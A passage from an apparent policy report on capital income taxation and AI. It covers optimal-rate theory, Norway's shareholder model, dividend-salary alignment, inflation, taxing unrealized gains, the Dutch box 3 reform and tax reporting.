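According to the best-known results in tax theory, the ideal tax rate on the normal return to capital is zero. These results don't apply to economic rent, but a dividend usually contains both normal return and rent, so a government that taxes owners still has to consider the results when it chooses a rate.

### The case for a zero rate

In 1976, Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz studied a government that wants to redistribute from people who can earn a lot to people who can't. Suppose two engineers each earn $100,000. One spends it all immediately, and the other puts $20,000 in the bank for ten years. A tax on interest takes more from the saver, even though both can earn the same. A progressive wage tax can already redistribute from engineers to cleaners. A tax on interest discourages work in much the same way, because people work partly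 to pay for things later, and it also discourages saving.

The argument assumes that people differ only in how much they can earn, that the government can set any tax schedule it likes on wages, and that people with the same pay but different abilities would save the same amount. The first assumption fails because people also differ in what they inherit and in their luck with investments.

Kenneth Judd in 1985 and Christophe Chamley in 1986 concluded that the best tax rate on capital in the very long run is zero. In both models, as Straub and Werning (2020) describe them in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, people live forever, the government can use only proportional taxes on capital and labor, and a cap on the capital tax stops it from confiscating wealth. In Judd's version, workers spend everything they earn, capitalists live off their wealth, and the government cannot borrow.

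Suppose the capitalists stop adding to their wealth once it earns less than 5 percent after tax. With a 30 percent tax, a machine has to earn 7.14 percent before tax to be worth owning. The capitalists save less, so over time there are fewer machines and wages fall, as they did in the warehouse example when owners moved their capital abroad. Judd concluded that even a government that cared only about workers would eventually stop taxing capital.

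### Why the best rate is probably above zero

Straub and Werning proved that this conclusion does not follow even from Judd's and Chamley's own models. The result depends on how savers react to news of a future tax. The tax makes saving less rewarding, which encourages them to spend now, but it also makes them poorer later, which encourages them to save more. The intertemporal elasticity of substitution measures how readily people postpone spending when the return on saving rises. If it is below 1, the second effect is stronger. The government can then announce a tax that rises over time, and capitalists will build up wealth in advance, which raises wages and revenue for a long time. In Judd's model, the best tax then climbs toward a high permanent level. If the elasticity is above 1, the best tax does fall to zero, but an annual tax on wealth may take centuries to drop below 1 percent.

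In Chamley's model, where the government can borrow, the best policy keeps the capital tax at its cap forever if the elasticity is below 1 and public debt is high enough. This is because debt pushes up taxes on labor, and the capital tax helps lower them. The result is somewhat relevant to the heavily indebted governments the IMF is advising.

Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, agrees that Judd's result depended on an unstated assumption about saving. But the new result is no better as a guide to actual rates. In one version of Judd's model, the tax on wealth rises toward 100 percent and the capital stock falls toward zero. Chari (2015), in *Discussion of Straub & Werning's Positive Long Run Capital Taxation*, pointed out that an early version of Straub and Werning's paper could be misread as showing that rich countries' existing capital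 taxes are optimal. The models remove an argument for a zero rate, but they don't show that existing taxes are optimal or provide an argument for a rate of 30 percent.

Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed a more usable approach in *A Simpler Theory of Optimal Capital Taxation* (2018). In their simplest case, the best flat rate on capital income is

(1 − g) / (1 − g + e)

Here e is the percentage by which capital income falls when the fraction that owners keep after tax falls by 1 percent, and g is how much the government values an extra dollar for people with capital income, relative to an extra dollar for the average person.

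| Response of capital income (e) | Best rate if an owner's dollar counts half (g = 0.5) | Best rate if it counts for nothing (g = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 percent | 80 percent |
| 0.5 | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 | 33 percent | 50 percent |
| 4 | 11 percent | 20 percent |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row corresponds to the old zero-tax result. The percentages above it depend on a measurement that a ministry can attempt and a value judgment that politicians should make. A ministry should compare these percentages with the total tax on capital income, including company tax, not just the dividend rate.

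Unequal returns are another reason to tax capital income. Suppose two nurses with the same salary each invest $100,000, and one earns 2 percent while the other earns 8. A tax on wages would take the same amount from both. Bastani and Waldenström (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, cite evidence that returns differ widely between people and describe simulations of what this means for tax rates. In these simulations, most people should pay a higher rate on capital income than on wages if returns rise with the amount invested. This is not the case if high returns go mainly to people with high earning ability, presumably because a progressive wage tax already reaches many of those people.

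The IMF proposal gives further reasons against taxing only labor. Taxing wages heavily and capital lightly discourages people from investing in their own education and encourages companies to automate too much. It also helps highly skilled people who save so that they can later work less and pay the low tax rates meant for the poor.

Taken together, this makes a fairly strong case for some tax on capital income and a weak case for any particular number.

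### Whether AI changes the answer

AI could raise the best tax rate on capital income by lowering labor's share of income, widening pay gaps or making investment returns more unequal. In 2024, Bastani and Waldenström looked for evidence of each and found little.

They reported that labor's share of national income had been fairly stable in most OECD countries, at 70 to 90 percent in both 1995 and 2021, and therefore saw no need to change the balance between taxes on labor and capital. These figures are higher than the 60 percent used earlier because they leave out the income needed to replace worn-out equipment. Labor's share fell in the United States but appears to have risen in France, Italy and Britain.

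Their data end before generative AI became common, so they cannot show what happens next. The newer evidence is mixed. In October 2026, Georgieva cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific in which demand for workers fell by about 10 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI but grew for people who can use it. Outside the United States, there is still no clear fall in labor's share for a ministry to respond to.

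Bastani and Waldenström describe a model by Kina and colleagues in which machines help skilled workers more than unskilled ones. The best tax rate on capital income in this model is 60 percent, compared with 48 percent without that feature. The higher rate narrows the pay gap, much as a robot tax would. But AI may help less skilled workers more. In a study of customer support staff, an AI tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 percent, and nearly all of the gain went to inexperienced and less skilled workers. If that pattern is typical, this argument for a higher rate weakens as AI spreads, or even reverses.

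AI could either narrow or widen the gap in returns between small and rich savers. Cheap AI advice might help small savers invest as skillfully as rich ones, but the most profitable AI companies might stay private and sell shares only to large investors. Bastani and Waldenström add that concentrated profits need not lead to concentrated incomes if workers' pension funds own the companies.

AI alone doesn't yet justify a much higher tax rate on capital income. But a finance ministry can reduce the differences between the rates on wages, dividends and interest now, because they cost the government money whether or not AI displaces workers.

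### Three ways to arrange the rates

A hypothetical country taxes company profits at 25 percent. It taxes wages at 25 percent up to $60,000 and 47.5 percent above that. An accountant there earns a salary of $80,000, $5,000 in interest and $15,000 in dividends.

With **one progressive schedule for all income**, she pays the wage rates on her total income of $100,000. The tax is $15,000 on the first $60,000 and $19,000 on the rest, or $34,000 in all. She pays 47.5 percent on her dividends after the company has paid 25 percent on the same profit, so the total tax on that profit is 60.6 percent.

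A government can prevent this by giving her credit for the company's tax, as Australia does. Her $15,000 dividend came from $20,000 of profit, on which the company paid $5,000 in tax. She declares the full $20,000, owes $9,500 on it at 47.5 percent, subtracts the $5,000 and pays $4,500. The total tax on the profit is then 47.5 percent, the same rate as on her salary. Extending the credit to foreign shares is harder because her government would be refunding tax that another government had collected. Without the credit, the profit behind her shares in a foreign AI company is taxed more heavily than the profit behind her shares in a local bank.

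Under a **dual income tax**, she pays $24,500 on her salary under the progressive schedule and a flat rate on her interest and dividends. At 30 percent, the tax on $20,000 of interest and dividends is $6,000, which brings her total to $30,500. The Nordic countries introduced taxes of this kind in the early 1990s. A flat rate removes the incentive to move savings into the name of a spouse or child in a lower bracket. Bastani and Waldenström note that governments usually tax capital income proportionally for this reason, since it is hard to verify who the real saver is.

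This approach is hardest to apply to the self-employed, whose profit has to be split between labor and capital income. The usual rule assumes a return on the assets in the business and treats the rest of the profit as labor income. If the accountant opened her own unincorporated practice with $50,000 of equipment and made a profit of $200,000, an assumed return of 5 percent would give her $2,500 of capital income and $197,500 of labor income. Until 2005, Norway applied a similar rule to companies whose working owners held at least two-thirds of the shares, but many owners avoided it by bringing in passive shareholders.

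**Norway's shareholder model** replaced that rule in 2006 and applies regardless of who works in the company. Altinn's *Tax for personal shareholders in private limited companies*, a guide on the Norwegian government's business portal, gives a 2026 example of an owner who put NOK 30,000 into a company and takes out a NOK 50,000 dividend.

1. The owner multiplies the NOK 30,000 she paid for the shares by a risk-free interest rate, here 3 percent. The result, NOK 900, is tax-free.
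2. She subtracts it from the dividend, which leaves NOK 49,100.
3. She multiplies this by 1.72, which gives NOK 84,452.
4. She pays 22 percent of that amount, or about NOK 18,580.

The multiplication by 1.72 serves only to raise the effective tax rate from 22 percent to 37.84 percent. If the dividend is smaller than the tax-free amount, the owner carries the unused part forward and can subtract it from a later dividend or from her gain when she sells.

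The model separates the return on savings from other profit well. An investor who paid NOK 1 million for her shares and received the same NOK 50,000 dividend would get NOK 30,000 of it tax-free and owe only NOK 7,568. The first owner's dividend must come mostly from her work or from economic rent, because no ordinary investment of NOK 30,000 pays NOK 50,000 a year. If the first owner sells her company to an AI investor for NOK 10 million, the buyer can receive NOK 300,000 a year tax-free, but only after the seller has paid tax on a gain of almost NOK 10 million.

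A risk-free rate is lower than the return shareholders usually want, because shares can lose value. The treatment of losses makes up for much of the difference. According to the Norwegian tax authority's page *Gains, losses or dividends on shares*, investors deduct losses at the same 37.84 percent rate they pay on gains. Someone who loses NOK 100,000 on shares saves NOK 37,840 in tax if she has enough other income to deduct the loss from. Because the government shares in both her gains and her losses, the tax reduces her risk along with her expected return.

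The table shows how much tax a top earner and the company together pay on an extra $100 under each arrangement. The Norwegian-style row uses the imaginary country's company rate, a 25 percent tax on interest, and a 30 percent tax on dividends above the tax-free amount.

| Arrangement | Wages | Interest | Distributed profit up to a normal return | Distributed profit above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
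| One schedule, with credit for company tax | $47.50 | $47.50 | $47.50 | $47.50 |
| Dual income tax, 30 percent on capital income | $47.50 | $30 | $47.50 | $47.50 |
| Norwegian style | $47.50 | $25 | $25 | $47.50 |

Norway's version suits a government that wants to tax AI rents but worries about discouraging investment. It raises less from ordinary shareholders than the other two, and it requires a record of what every shareholder paid for their shares. It may also change soon. Schjødt's *The Norwegian national budget for 2026*, a law firm's summary, reports that Norway's government wants a commission to prepare a tax settlement in 2027.

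### When salary becomes profit

In all three rows, wages and profit above a normal return bear the same total tax. A government has to arrange this deliberately, because the company and its owner each pay part of the tax on profit. The combined rate on distributed profit is

1 − (1 − company rate) × (1 − dividend rate)

With a company rate of 25 percent and a dividend rate of 30 percent, the owner keeps 0.75 × 0.70, or 52.5 percent, of the profit, so the combined rate is 47.5 percent.

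Now suppose the government taxes dividends at only 15 percent. A consultant who owns her company and already earns enough to pay the top rate can take another $100,000 as salary or as profit.

| | As salary | As profit |
|---|---|---|
| Company tax | 0 | $25,000 |
| Tax on salary or dividend | $47,500 | $11,250 |
| What she keeps | $52,500 | $63,750 |

She saves $11,250 a year by calling the money profit, without changing her work. An employee in the same job can't do this unless she leaves and sells her services back to her employer through a company. AI makes that easier for some people, since one person with good software can now run a business that used to need an office. AI also makes it harder for an inspector to judge how much of the profit is pay for the owner's work, a judgment that isn't needed if the rates are aligned.

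A ministry can rearrange the formula to find the dividend rate it needs:

dividend rate = 1 − (1 − top wage rate) / (1 − company rate)

| Company rate | Dividend rate that matches a 47.5 percent top wage rate |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 34.4 percent |
| 25 percent | 30 percent |
| 30 percent | 25 percent |

A cut in company tax or an increase in the top rate on wages therefore calls for a higher dividend tax. DevelopmentAid's *Governments advance tax reforms in 2025 as fiscal pressures mount* reports that personal income tax changes that year included higher top rates. A government that raised its top rate from 47.5 to 50 percent and left the dividend tax at 30 percent would open a gap of 2.5 points.

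The comparison should also include social contributions, at least where paying more does not earn the worker a bigger pension. If an employer pays 10 percent on top of the salary, each $110 the company spends leaves the worker with $52.50. The total tax is then 52.3 percent, and the matching dividend rate is 36.4 percent. Norway's top rates nearly match, at 51.5 percent on distributed profit and 53.9 percent on salary, including the employer's contribution, according to Altinn's calculations.

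Aligning the top rates doesn't make rates equal for everyone. A small business owner will still pay herself a salary until she reaches the 47.5 percent bracket, and then take dividends. This does little harm, because the lower brackets are there for anyone with a modest income. A bigger problem is that she can leave profit in the company, pay 25 percent now and put off the dividend tax for years. She might also borrow the money from the company. Norway generally taxes such loans as dividends, according to Altinn, and treats a repayment as new capital so that the owner doesn't pay tax on the same money twice.

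### Why companies would rather pay interest

Under the dual income tax in the table, interest is taxed less than dividends because it isn't subject to company tax. If the consultant lends her company $1 million at 5 percent instead of buying new shares, the $50,000 she receives each year is taxed at 30 percent rather than 47.5 percent, which saves her $8,750. She would save more by charging 10 percent, so a government needs a rule that treats interest above the market rate as a dividend.

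A government that followed the IMF's advice only for dividends would widen this gap and encourage companies to borrow. With a 40 percent dividend tax, the combined rate on distributed profit would be 55 percent, compared with 30 percent on interest. Companies with a lot of debt are more likely to fail in a downturn, which is a worry because borrowing already funds so much of the spending on data centers.

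The Norwegian model taxes shareholders and lenders equally on ordinary returns. A company that earns 3.85 percent on its shareholders' money pays 22 percent tax on that return and has 3 percent left, which the shareholders can receive tax-free. A lender who earns 3.85 percent interest and pays 22 percent tax on it also keeps 3 percent.

Other remedies work through the company tax. A government can let companies deduct a normal return on shareholders' money, as they already do with interest, but it then loses tax on that return, even from investments made years ago. Or it can stop companies from deducting interest, which raises revenue but hurts firms that can't easily sell shares. Changes to the personal tax don't affect lenders that are exempt from it. A tax-exempt pension fund, for example, still receives interest on which no tax has been paid, while the profit on its shares has been taxed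 at 25 percent in the company.

### How inflation raises the tax on savings

A saver who earns 5 percent interest while prices rise by 3 percent is about 2 percent better off. Most governments tax the full 5 percent, so a 30 percent tax takes 1.5 percentage points, or 75 percent of her real return. The next table keeps the real return at 2 percent and changes only inflation.

| Inflation | Interest rate | Tax at 30 percent | Real return after tax | Tax as a share of the real return |
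|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 percent | 0.6 points | 1.4 percent | 30 percent |
| 2 percent | 4 percent | 1.2 points | 0.8 percent | 60 percent |
| 3 percent | 5 percent | 1.5 points | 0.5 percent | 75 percent |
| 5 percent | 7 percent | 2.1 points | −0.1 percent | 105 percent |

Inflation matters much less for economic rent. An investor who earns 25 percent a year has a real return of 22 percent and pays 7.5 points of it in tax, an effective rate of 34 percent. An ordinary interest tax therefore takes the largest share of real income from cautious people with bank deposits. Borrowers gain from the same rule. For a company that pays 5 percent interest, the real cost is 2 percent, and a deduction at 25 percent cuts it to 0.75 percent.

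The most accurate remedy is to tax only real interest. The bank would report the full 5 percent, and the saver would pay the 30 percent tax only on the 2 percent left after inflation. But the government would also have to limit borrowers' deductions to real interest. Otherwise someone could borrow $100,000 at 5 percent, deduct the whole $5,000 and save $1,500 in tax, then deposit the money at 5 percent and pay only $600 in tax, gaining $900 a year. Limiting the deduction would prevent this, but where homeowners can deduct mortgage interest, it would cut their deduction on a $100,000 mortgage from $5,000 to $2,000.

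A lower flat rate is simpler. At 3 percent inflation, a 12 percent tax on the full interest takes 30 percent of the real return. But that rate would be far too low for the investor with the 25 percent return, who would pay less than 14 percent of her real gain. It would also be wrong as soon as inflation changed.

A tax-free return like Norway's adjusts automatically for inflation, because interest rates tend to rise with it. It also exempts the real risk-free return. Norway gives this exemption only to shareholders. A Norwegian with money in the bank pays 22 percent on all her interest. At 5 percent interest and 3 percent inflation, the tax is 55 percent of her real return.

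### Protecting small savers

A retired cleaner with $20,000 in the bank at 5 percent receives $1,000 in interest. Inflation of 3 percent costs her $600, and a 30 percent tax on the full $1,000 takes $300 of the remaining $400. A flat rate may also be higher than the rate on her pension. Germany lets people choose to pay their ordinary income tax rate on capital income if that is lower.

Many governments also exempt a fixed amount of capital income each year. An allowance of $1,000 would save the cleaner $300, which is all the tax she owes on her capital income. A millionaire would also save $300, but that is a much smaller share of a millionaire's income. With ten million savers, the allowance would cost at most $3 billion a year, and the tax authority would not have to collect many tiny payments. It does not encourage saving by people whose capital income is already above $1,000.

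A generous allowance for dividends also reopens the gap between the tax on salary and the tax on profit. Britain introduced a £5,000 allowance in 2016, which any owner of a small company could use by taking dividends in place of salary, and had cut it to £500 by 2024. Families can multiply an allowance by putting shares in the names of several relatives.

Tax-free savings accounts with a yearly limit on deposits avoid some of this, but people who already have savings can move them into the account, while people with nothing to save get no benefit. This matters for AI in particular. Bastani and Waldenström suggest encouraging wider share ownership and pension funds that invest in companies specializing in new technologies, so that more people receive part of the profits, but a tax break helps only those who can afford the shares.

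A tax-free rate of return is a poor substitute for a fixed allowance if the aim is to help small savers, because the exempt amount grows with wealth. A 3 percent rate would exempt $600 of income for someone with $20,000 in shares and $300,000 for someone with $10 million.

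## Taxing gains that have not been paid out

A higher tax on dividends and interest raises nothing from a company that pays neither. In the earlier example, the translation company kept all the extra profit from AI, and its shareholders owed no more tax than before. A fast-growing company often has good reason to keep its profits, because it can earn more on the money than its shareholders could elsewhere. The shareholders then get almost all of their return through a higher share price.

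A company can also pay out cash by buying back its own shares, which is usually taxed less than a dividend. At a tax rate of 25 percent, shareholders pay $25 on a $100 dividend. If the company instead spends the $100 on shares that the sellers bought for $60, the sellers pay 25 percent of their $40 gain, or $10. The other shareholders own a larger part of the company and owe no tax.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, earned about $120 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. It spent about $40 billion on buybacks and paid about $1 billion in dividends, while its market value rose by roughly $1 trillion. A 25 percent tax on those dividends would have raised only about $250 million, even if every shareholder had owed it. Meta and Alphabet paid their first dividends in 2024, and Amazon had still paid none by early 2026.

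Unlisted AI companies have paid out even less relative to their owners' gains. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and $500 billion a year later. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. Some of that increase was new money from investors, but existing owners still gained at least $150 billion in five months. Those who didn't sell had no dividend or sale to report.

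### What delay is worth

Suppose an investor puts $1 into shares that grow by 7 percent a year for 20 years, and the tax rate on gains is 25 percent.

| When the investor pays the tax | What she has after 20 years | Effective tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | $2.78 | 25 percent |
| On sale, after 20 years | $3.15 | 15.6 percent |
| Never, because she dies first and the law wipes out the gain | $3.87 | 0 |

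With a yearly tax, her money grows by 5.25 percent a year. If she pays the tax only when she sells, she earns a return on money that would otherwise have gone to the government, as if it had given her an interest-free loan. She ends up with as much as if her shares had grown by about 5.9 percent a year after tax, so the tax reduces her annual return by only 15.6 percent.

The effective rate falls to about 10 percent if she holds the shares for 40 years, or if she holds them for 20 years but they grow by 15 percent a year. Delay therefore lowers the effective rate most on exceptional gains, which a government would most like to tax because they are the most likely to contain economic rent.

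Inflation is a reasonable argument for accepting some delay in taxing gains. At 3 percent inflation, a yearly tax takes about 44 percent of the investor's real return, while a tax on sale takes about 27 percent.

The tax on sale also encourages people to keep investments they would otherwise replace, an effect known as lock-in. After 20 years, the investor has shares worth $3.87 and would have $3.15 left if she sold. If she plans to cash out a year later, a new investment has to earn 8.6 percent that year to match the 7 percent on her old shares. If she expects to die within the year and her gain would then go untaxed, the new investment has to earn 31 percent. As a result, money stays in old companies even when newer ones could make better use of it.

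### Death, loans and private companies

In the United States, heirs treat the market value on the day of death as their purchase price. If they sell at that price, neither they nor the estate owes tax on the earlier gain. A separate estate tax may apply, but only to estates above $15 million per person in 2026, and it falls on the whole value of the estate, regardless of how much is gain.

An owner who needs money before then can borrow it. A loan isn't income, because she has to pay it back. Suppose a founder owns $100 million of shares that cost her almost nothing, spends $2 million a year, and dies after 20 years. The shares grow by 7 percent a year, and the bank charges 5 percent interest on loans.

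If she sells shares, she has to sell $2.67 million worth a year to have $2 million after tax, and she leaves her heirs about $278 million. If she borrows, she owes the bank about $66 million when she dies. Her heirs sell enough shares to repay the loan, owe no tax on the gain, and keep about $321 million. About $27 million of the $43 million difference comes from the tax she didn't pay and the growth on it. The rest comes from earning 7 percent on money borrowed at 5 percent, which could turn into a loss if the shares did badly. Without the exemption at death, borrowing would only postpone the tax.

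An investor can also hold her shares through a private company and leave the dividends there, just as a small business owner can with her profit. The Netherlands taxes the owner of a stake of at least 5 percent in a company only when the company pays out profit or the owner sells. In its answers to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, 2026), the government acknowledged that this delay can make a private company attractive to long-term investors, despite the cost of running one.

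Since 2023, the Netherlands has taxed most borrowing above €500,000 from a person's own company as if it were a dividend. Opposition senators described a way to stay under the limit. An investor puts €1 million into a new company, which invests it and makes a profit. The company then returns the €1 million, tax-free if she follows the right legal steps, and lends her €500,000. She now has €1.5 million to spend and owes no tax on a payout. The government called structures designed only to avoid tax undesirable, but confirmed that the rule doesn't cover such a loan. The tax office can still treat a loan as a dividend if its terms are uncommercial.

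### A yearly tax on listed shares

The most direct remedy is to tax the rise in value each year, whether or not the owner sells. Listed shares are easy to value because the stock exchange publishes a price every trading day. Unlisted companies are much harder to value. A funding round sets a price for the newest shares, which often come with rights that older shares lack, so applying that price to every share can overstate the value of a founder's stake.

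The founder may also lack cash. If her $100 million of shares double in value, she owes $25 million and might have to sell an eighth of her stake. This isn't much of a hardship for someone with $200 million of listed shares, but she could lose control of the company if she has to sell repeatedly. The government could let her pay in installments with interest, or accept shares as payment.

Losses are a bigger problem. Suppose the price halves the next year. The founder's remaining shares are now worth $87.5 million, and she has paid $25 million in tax on a gain that has mostly vanished. If the government refunds 25 percent of her $87.5 million loss, she gets back about $21.9 million. Her net tax is then about $3.1 million, which is 25 percent of the $12.5 million she gained by selling some shares before the price fell. If she can only deduct the loss from future gains, she may wait years for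 the money. Refunds are fairer, but the government would have to pay them during a stock market crash, when its other revenue is probably falling too.

AI shares are so volatile that the choice of valuation date matters. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on January 27, 2025. Using an average price over several weeks would keep one day's trading from determining a tax bill, but it wouldn't protect owners from a longer fall in price between the valuation and the payment.

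A tax that covers only listed shares also gives founders a reason to keep their companies private. To avoid this, the government needs another way to remove the benefit of delaying tax on unlisted shares.

### How the Netherlands planned a yearly tax and backed away

The Netherlands nearly adopted yearly taxation for ordinary investors. Its tax on savings and investments, known as box 3, covers bank deposits, second homes, and shareholdings below 5 percent. Before it introduced box 3 in 2001, the country taxed interest and dividends but not capital gains. According to Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2025), the government's explanation of its reform bill, people responded by using savings products that converted interest into untaxed gains and by borrowing to invest, because they could deduct the interest they paid. A government that raised only its tax on dividends and interest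 would encourage the same behavior.

Box 3 avoided the problem by taxing an assumed return, initially 4 percent a year, regardless of what people's assets earned. This was simple to administer, but it became hard to defend as interest on savings fell toward zero. A new formula in 2017 used average returns and an assumed mix of savings and investments.

In December 2021, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that this formula violated the European Convention on Human Rights whenever the assumed return was higher than the actual one. According to the court's summary (Hoge Raad, 2024), the tax weighed heavily on people who chose not to take risks and treated unlucky investors like successful ones. Parliament passed a replacement that assumed, for 2017, a return of 0.25 percent on bank deposits and 5.39 percent on other assets. Someone with €100,000 in shares would have been assumed to earn €5,390 even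 if she had lost money. In June 2024, the court rejected that version too.

The judges did not object to taxing unrealized gains and counted them as part of the actual return, which they defined without adjusting for inflation or losses in other years. Taxpayers can now ask to pay on their actual return if it is lower than the assumed one, but those who earned more still pay only on the assumed return. This costs the treasury an estimated €3.5 billion a year, according to *Cabinet hopeful of securing majority for capital gains tax plan* (Darroch, 2026).

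The government's original reform bill would have taxed actual returns from 2028, including most unrealized gains. An investor's gain for the year would be the value of her assets at the end, minus their value at the start and any money she added, plus any money she withdrew. If her shares went from €100,000 to €120,000 while she added €10,000 and withdrew €5,000, her gain would be €15,000. She would pay tax on that gain and on her interest and dividends, minus costs, and could deduct losses from other years' income.

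The bill made an exception for real estate and shares in start-ups because they are hard to turn into cash. Their owners would pay tax on gains only when they realized them. For other assets, the government argued that a yearly tax would prevent long delays in taxing gains and spare banks and investors from keeping records of purchase prices for decades.

Even this bill would have missed the largest AI fortunes, because a founder's stake of 5 percent or more in a company falls outside box 3. Box 3 assets were worth €849 billion at the start of 2022, including €389 billion in savings and only €184 billion in securities.

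The lower house passed the bill early in 2026, but the Senate postponed its vote amid speculation that two coalition parties would reject it (Darroch, 2026, *Setback for asset tax plan as BBB threatens to force Senate vote*). In September, the coalition proposed taxing gains only when assets are sold. The finance ministry estimated that this would cost about €15 billion up to 2035 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *The box 3 tax changes*). The compromise also reduced the tax-free allowance, so small savers would help pay for a delay that mostly benefits long-term investors.

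The government will collect some of the €15 billion later, when people sell their assets, but it permanently loses what they gain by paying later. Under the amended 2027 tax plan, the general rate is 35.5 percent, with a higher rate on returns above €60,000 a year, according to Hart van Nederland's *VVD-fractie Eerste Kamer gaat voor belastingplan stemmen* (2026). For shares that grow by 7 percent a year for 20 years, a 35.5 percent tax on sale equals a yearly tax of about 23 percent on the gains.

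The cabinet put the change into a second bill that amends the first. Eerste Kamer's *Mondeling overleg over box 3* (2026) describes the plan, which would tax shares and other financial instruments on sale but continue to tax a small number of other assets yearly until 2030. From then on, the cabinet wants to tax gains on all assets, including crypto, only on realization. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, objected to running two systems for such a short time. In Raad van State's *Advies over de Novelle uitbreiding vermogenswinstbelasting box 3* (2026), it said the temporary mix would require 252 full-time staff and about €31 million in extra costs. It called a 2028 start irresponsible and advised the government to withdraw both bills and introduce a single new system in 2030.

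The cabinet instead moved the start to 2029, and the lower house passed the amending bill on November 12. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer stemt in met box 3-belasting op vermogenswinst* (2026) reported that support from three right-wing opposition parties made a Senate majority look likely. Two days earlier, Darroch had written that the cabinet still needed one more party in the Senate.

At a Senate hearing on November 24, the tax office said 2029 was realistic if the government resolves the concerns of banks and tax advisers. The banks asked not to be made to build systems for 2029 that they would have to change in 2030, according to Eerste Kamer's *Deskundigenbijeenkomst over novelle box 3* (2026). The Senate's finance committee has scheduled the amending bill for debate on December 14 and 15, if the government answers written questions in time, according to Eerste Kamer's *Nieuws uit de commissies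 van 1 december 2026* (2026). Neither bill is law yet, and the old tax on assumed returns remains in force.

The Netherlands never tried yearly taxation, so its retreat is stronger evidence about politics and preparation than about the tax itself. A ministry considering a yearly tax should settle the exceptions before banks start building their systems. It should also decide how to treat private companies, because a yearly tax on personal investments gives wealthy people another reason to move those investments into a company.

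### An interest charge on delayed tax

A government can let owners pay the tax when they sell and charge interest for the delay. The tax office assumes that the shares grew at a steady rate, works out the tax for each year, and adds interest up to the date of sale. In the 20-year example, with interest at 5.25 percent, the owner pays $1.09 on a gain of $2.87. She keeps $2.78, including her original $1, which is the same as under the yearly tax, so she no longer gains by waiting.

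Because this method collects the tax when the asset is sold, the government needs no earlier valuation and the owner has cash to pay. It is therefore well suited to shares in unlisted AI companies. The United States already uses a version of it for some foreign investment funds, spreading the gain evenly over the years the investor held the fund.

Volatile prices make the calculation less accurate. If a company's shares were flat for 19 years and soared in the twentieth, the owner would pay interest on gains that didn't exist for most of that time. If they soared in the first year, she would pay too little interest. An owner who sells at a loss owes neither tax nor interest, but she needs other gains or a refund to benefit from the loss.

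The charge may also be hard to defend politically. Although the official rate is 25 percent, it takes 38 percent of the gain after 20 years and about 52 percent after 40 years. Owners who expect a future government to abolish the charge would have a strong reason to delay selling, and the treasury receives nothing until they sell.

### Treating death, gifts and loans as sales

Canada taxes gains at death as if the owner had sold everything that day, except assets left to a spouse. This ends the permanent exemption, but investors still keep much of the benefit of delaying the tax. An investor who dies after holding shares for 40 years would still pay an effective rate of only about 10 percent, unless the government added an interest charge.

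Valuing assets at death is less of a burden than valuing them every year, because it happens only once and many countries already value estates for inheritance tax. Heirs to a family business can have serious trouble finding the cash for the tax and may need years to pay it. Share prices may also fall before heirs can sell, so a fair law would let them use a later, lower value. The estate should be able to deduct the dead owner's unused losses from the final gain or from gains in earlier years.

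In Australia, heirs generally take over the original purchase price and pay tax on the whole gain when they sell. Nobody has to value the assets or find cash for the tax when the owner dies, but a family can delay the tax for generations and must keep the purchase records for just as long. The United States applies a similar rule to lifetime gifts. A government that taxes gains at death should normally tax them on gifts as well, or people will avoid the tax by giving their shares away shortly before they die.

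Taxing loans is a narrower remedy. When the founder borrows $2 million against shares that cost her almost nothing, the government would treat her as having sold $2 million of them and collect $0.5 million. It would then add $2 million to her purchase price so that she isn't taxed twice on the same gain. The loan shows that she can turn her gain into money, even though it doesn't make her richer, and this answers the objection that she has no cash to pay the tax. The bank has also already valued the shares as security.

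If the shares later collapse, she will have paid tax on a gain she never received, so she needs a refund or a loss she can deduct elsewhere. The bank may also demand early repayment if the price falls, and a forced sale would produce a loss when she has few gains to set it against.

The hardest part is deciding which loans the rule should cover. A bank may lend to a billionaire without naming any shares as security because it knows she can repay. If the rule covered every loan, it would also apply to a family that borrows against a house that has risen in value. A high exemption would protect most families, but wealthy owners can borrow up to the legal limit, as the Dutch limit of €500,000 shows. Taxing gains at death would remove most of the advantage of these loans without inspectors having to examine any of them.

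## Finding the income and collecting the tax

A government can collect tax on capital income only if it knows about the income. Suppose an investor receives $10,000 a year in dividends and $2,000 in interest on a bank deposit. Her country taxes both at 30 percent, so she owes $3,600. The amount the government actually collects depends mostly on where she keeps the shares and the deposit.

### A dividend and a deposit at home

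If she keeps both in her home country, the law can require the company to deduct $3,000 from her dividend and the bank to deduct $600 from her interest. This **withholding** collects the full $3,600 in tax even if she never files a return. **Third-party reporting** requires the company and the bank to tell the tax office her name, her tax number and how much they paid her.

A government that relies only on withholding has to use a flat rate, because the bank doesn't know what else the taxpayer earns. With only reports from banks, it can apply any rate it likes, but it has to collect the tax from the taxpayer, who may have spent the money.

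Reports from employers, banks and companies are still enough on their own to get most people to declare their income. In an experiment that Henrik Kleven and colleagues published in 2011, the Danish tax office audited about 20,000 people at random. Those audited had hidden almost none of the income that an employer or bank had already reported, but around 40 percent of the income that only they had to report. The US tax authority estimates that Americans leave out about 6 percent of interest, dividends and similar income, which banks and companies report, but 55 percent of income such as rent and sole traders' profits, which hardly anyone else reports.

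Even within its own country, the tax office can easily miss income earned by a landlord, private lender or small business owner. It may also misjudge a gain on shares if the broker who sells them doesn't know what the investor paid.

### The same income through a foreign bank

Now suppose the investor moves her deposit to a foreign bank, which also holds her shares in a foreign AI supplier. The supplier's country withholds 15 percent of her dividend, or $1,500. Her own country credits that against her tax and charges her the remaining $1,500. Many countries don't tax foreigners' bank interest, so she owes her own country the full $600 on her interest. If she declares nothing, her government loses $2,100.

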